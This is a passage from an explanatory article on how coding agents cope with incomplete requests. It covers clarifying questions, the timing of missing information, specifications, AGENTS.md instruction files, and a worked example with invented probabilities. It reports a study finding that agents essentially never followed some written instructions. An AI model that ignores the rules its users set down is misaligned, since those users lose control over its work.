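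| Model | Correct decisions, mild encouragement | Correct decisions, strong encouragement | Success with questions, as a share of success with the full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 76% | Up to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 63% | Up to 80% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 51% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 52% | 54% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | – |

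Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and Llama asked about nearly everything when strongly encouraged to ask. Only the two Claude Sonnet models became good at telling the reports apart.

Asking questions helped every model, raising success by up to 74% over the short report alone. The last column includes problems that the agent could have solved without asking, so 89% does not mean that questions recovered 89% of the success lost to missing details. The prompt in this condition also told the agents that the user was holding back useful details and that they had to ask, a hint that agents don't get in ordinary use.

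When the agents had to ask, more questions didn't always bring more information. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions per problem and Qwen about six, yet they learned similar amounts. Llama asked the fewest, under three, and its questions were too general to reveal much. The Claude Sonnet models tended to read the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there, such as which input had failed. Deepseek often asked about technical details that the person reporting the problem wouldn't know.

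All these models are now outdated, and the shortened reports were vaguer than most real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also simulated a user who always replied immediately, whereas the main difficulty of asking a question three hours into a job is that the user may be slow to reply.

### When the answer comes late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly clarification loses its value during a run. They used 84 tasks from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a collection of requests made incomplete by removing goals, constraints, inputs or background. The researchers supplied the missing information at a set point in the run, in an "I should have mentioned" message, and the agents could not ask questions.

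The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal, short tasks with software tools | Missing constraint, code repair |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 81% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 81% |
| 30% | 50% | 74% |
| 50% | 44% | 74% |
| 70% | 39% | 74% |
| 90% | 39% | 68% |
| Never | 40% | 56% |

An agent that learns the goal late has probably spent its effort on the wrong thing. Code that breaks a constraint is often easier to repair than work toward the wrong goal, so learning about the constraint helped even near the end. According to the paper's abstract, information that arrives after the halfway point is worse than none, but the code-repair results contradict this. Longer delays did waste work in code repair. The average number of unnecessary actions before the information arrived rose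 from 0.7 to 10.4, although some of those actions may have taught the agent something.

These percentages come from small groups, with 18 combinations of task and model for the goals and 31 for the constraints. The type of task also matters, since the value of supplying a missing goal fell more slowly in code repair.

Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether and when to ask questions during office tasks, and none asked early. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

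### Specifications and instruction files

Programmers increasingly write down what an agent needs to know before it starts. In *spec-driven development*, a written specification guides the agent's work. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes three versions. Developers may write the specification first and let the code diverge from it, use tests to keep the two consistent, or edit only the specification and have the agent generate the code from it.

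Specifications take work to write and can go wrong. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active software projects. They found that implementation details may help the agent but make the specification go out of date sooner. Practitioners mostly described checking the code against the specification when they finished a change, not later. First drafts also need review. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), first reviews found a problem serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 items.

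A project can also have an *instruction file*, often named AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of every task. It works much like custom instructions in a chatbot and typically covers the project's structure, testing commands and coding style. More than 60,000 public projects have one. Three studies from 2026 ran agents on the same tasks with and without such files.

| Study and type of file | Effect on correct solutions | Effect on time or cost |
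|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, written by a model | 0.5% and 2% lower on two sets of tasks, neither significant | Cost 20% and 23% higher |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, written by developers | 2.4% higher, not significant | Cost up to 19% higher |
| Lulla and colleagues, from existing projects | Not measured | Median time 29% lower, median output 17% shorter |
| Khatri, from existing projects | Claude Code from 53.3% to 55.6%, Codex from 58.8% to 56.9%, neither significant | No consistent change |

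Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that agents followed the instructions in the files. Agents used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Overviews of the project didn't help them find the relevant code any sooner.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent on 124 code changes of at most 100 lines. With an AGENTS.md file, the agent finished sooner and wrote less, but the median total of tokens it processed barely changed. Differences in tasks and agents may explain why the two studies' efficiency results differ.

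Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, offers a reason for the lack of effect on correctness. When agents narrowly failed, they had usually made an engineering mistake that no fact about the project would have prevented. One sentence in a file did seem to help, a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner, but that result comes from only five tasks and could be chance. The whole study had only 17 tasks, so it would also have missed a modest effect on correctness.

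These experiments probably understate what instruction files can do. In both Gloaguen et al. and Lulla et al., a model wrote a detailed description of each task, which left less for the file to add. Passing the tests is also a narrow measure of success. *ANCHOR* (2026) points out that two agents can fix the same bug and pass the same tests while only one follows the project's rules. If a file says to reuse the company's own date functions, the tests may not reveal whether the agent did.

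Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that agents followed instructions more often than not, but essentially never followed some of them. For now, the best-supported advice comes from Gloaguen and colleagues, who recommend writing down only what the agent can't learn from the project.

### One change under three policies

A developer at the furniture company asks an agent to let customers filter tables by length. The database stores each table's size as text, such as "180 x 90 cm", so the agent replaces this column with two columns of numbers. The filter works and every test passes. But a separate program, which the agent can't see, reads the old column each night to print labels for the warehouse, so the next morning's labels have no sizes.

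Suppose the job takes four hours and the agent replaces the column after 30 minutes. If the problem appears only at the end, the agent has to redo 3.5 hours of work and the developer spends 40 minutes finding the cause. The developer could try to prevent this in three ways.

If the developer writes a full specification first, they spend 45 minutes describing the filter, the data and everything the agent must leave alone. They have a 60% chance of remembering to mention the label program.

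The developer writes the request in 2 minutes. The agent reads the code and, before starting work, asks questions that take the developer 10 minutes to answer. There is a 50% chance that one of these questions, such as "Does anything else use the size column?", brings up the label program.

With hourly check-ins, the agent gets the same short request but stops three times to list what it has changed, and the developer spends 5 minutes reading each list. At the first check-in, there is an 80% chance that reading "I replaced the size column" reminds the developer of the labels. If it does, only half an hour of work is wasted, and explaining the problem takes another 5 minutes.

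| | Planned effort | Chance of missing the constraint | Developer's average total time | Average agent work wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request only | 2 minutes | 100% | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Full specification | 45 minutes | 40% | 61 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| Questions at the start | 12 minutes | 50% | 32 minutes | 1.75 hours |
| Hourly check-ins | 17 minutes | 20% | 29 minutes | 1.1 hours |

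The probabilities are invented, but they reflect a real difference between the policies. The developer has to recall the label program unprompted when writing a specification, but only has to recognise a problem when they see it at a check-in. A template with a heading for prohibited behaviour, like the one in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, might help the developer remember the program.

For this one constraint, the full specification takes more of the developer's time than sending a single sentence and repairing the damage. It makes sense if it also prevents several other mistakes, or if mistakes waste a lot of work. Suppose the warehouse loses ten hours of work when the sizes are missing. The average loss is then four hours with the specification, five with the questions and two with the check-ins.

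The table leaves out the time the agent spends waiting for replies. If each reply takes half an hour, three check-ins delay the job by 1.5 hours, compared with half an hour for one round of questions. Under the value-of-information rule, it would be better to stop once, just before changing the database, because a wrong guess does the most harm at that step. If the agent also asks questions at the start, and the two chances of catching the problem are independent, the risk of missing it falls to 10%. The developer then spends about 23 minutes on average, and the agent wastes about 20 minutes of work.

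### What happened when agents tried it

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared similar policies on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. A simulated client knew the full requirements, while the agent began with an incomplete request. The table shows how often the finished software passed every test.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
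|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Questions at any time during the work | 26% | 13% |
| Questions before starting, then none | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Complete requirements worked best, but the experiment didn't count the effort of writing them. Asking questions at the start recovered more than half of the difference for one model and about half for the other. The most successful model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 67% of projects after asking questions at the start.

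The agents seem to have stopped asking too soon. When they finished their questions, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Understanding the answers was a smaller problem. The agents later incorrectly described 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could keep asking questions during the work. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up new answers with assumptions they had already built into the code. The agents may also have started coding before they knew enough. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on later conversation to make up for a poor start. But the agents chose when to ask, so the study did not test check-ins at set points, and it compared the two arrangements only for these two cheaper models.

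The simulated client's requirements also never changed, which favours settling everything first. In the real conversations behind the projects, about 31% of the requirements missing from the client's first request came up only after the first quarter of the exchange. Some clients may have known these requirements all along, but others may have worked them out only as the project went on, so questions at the start would have come too early.
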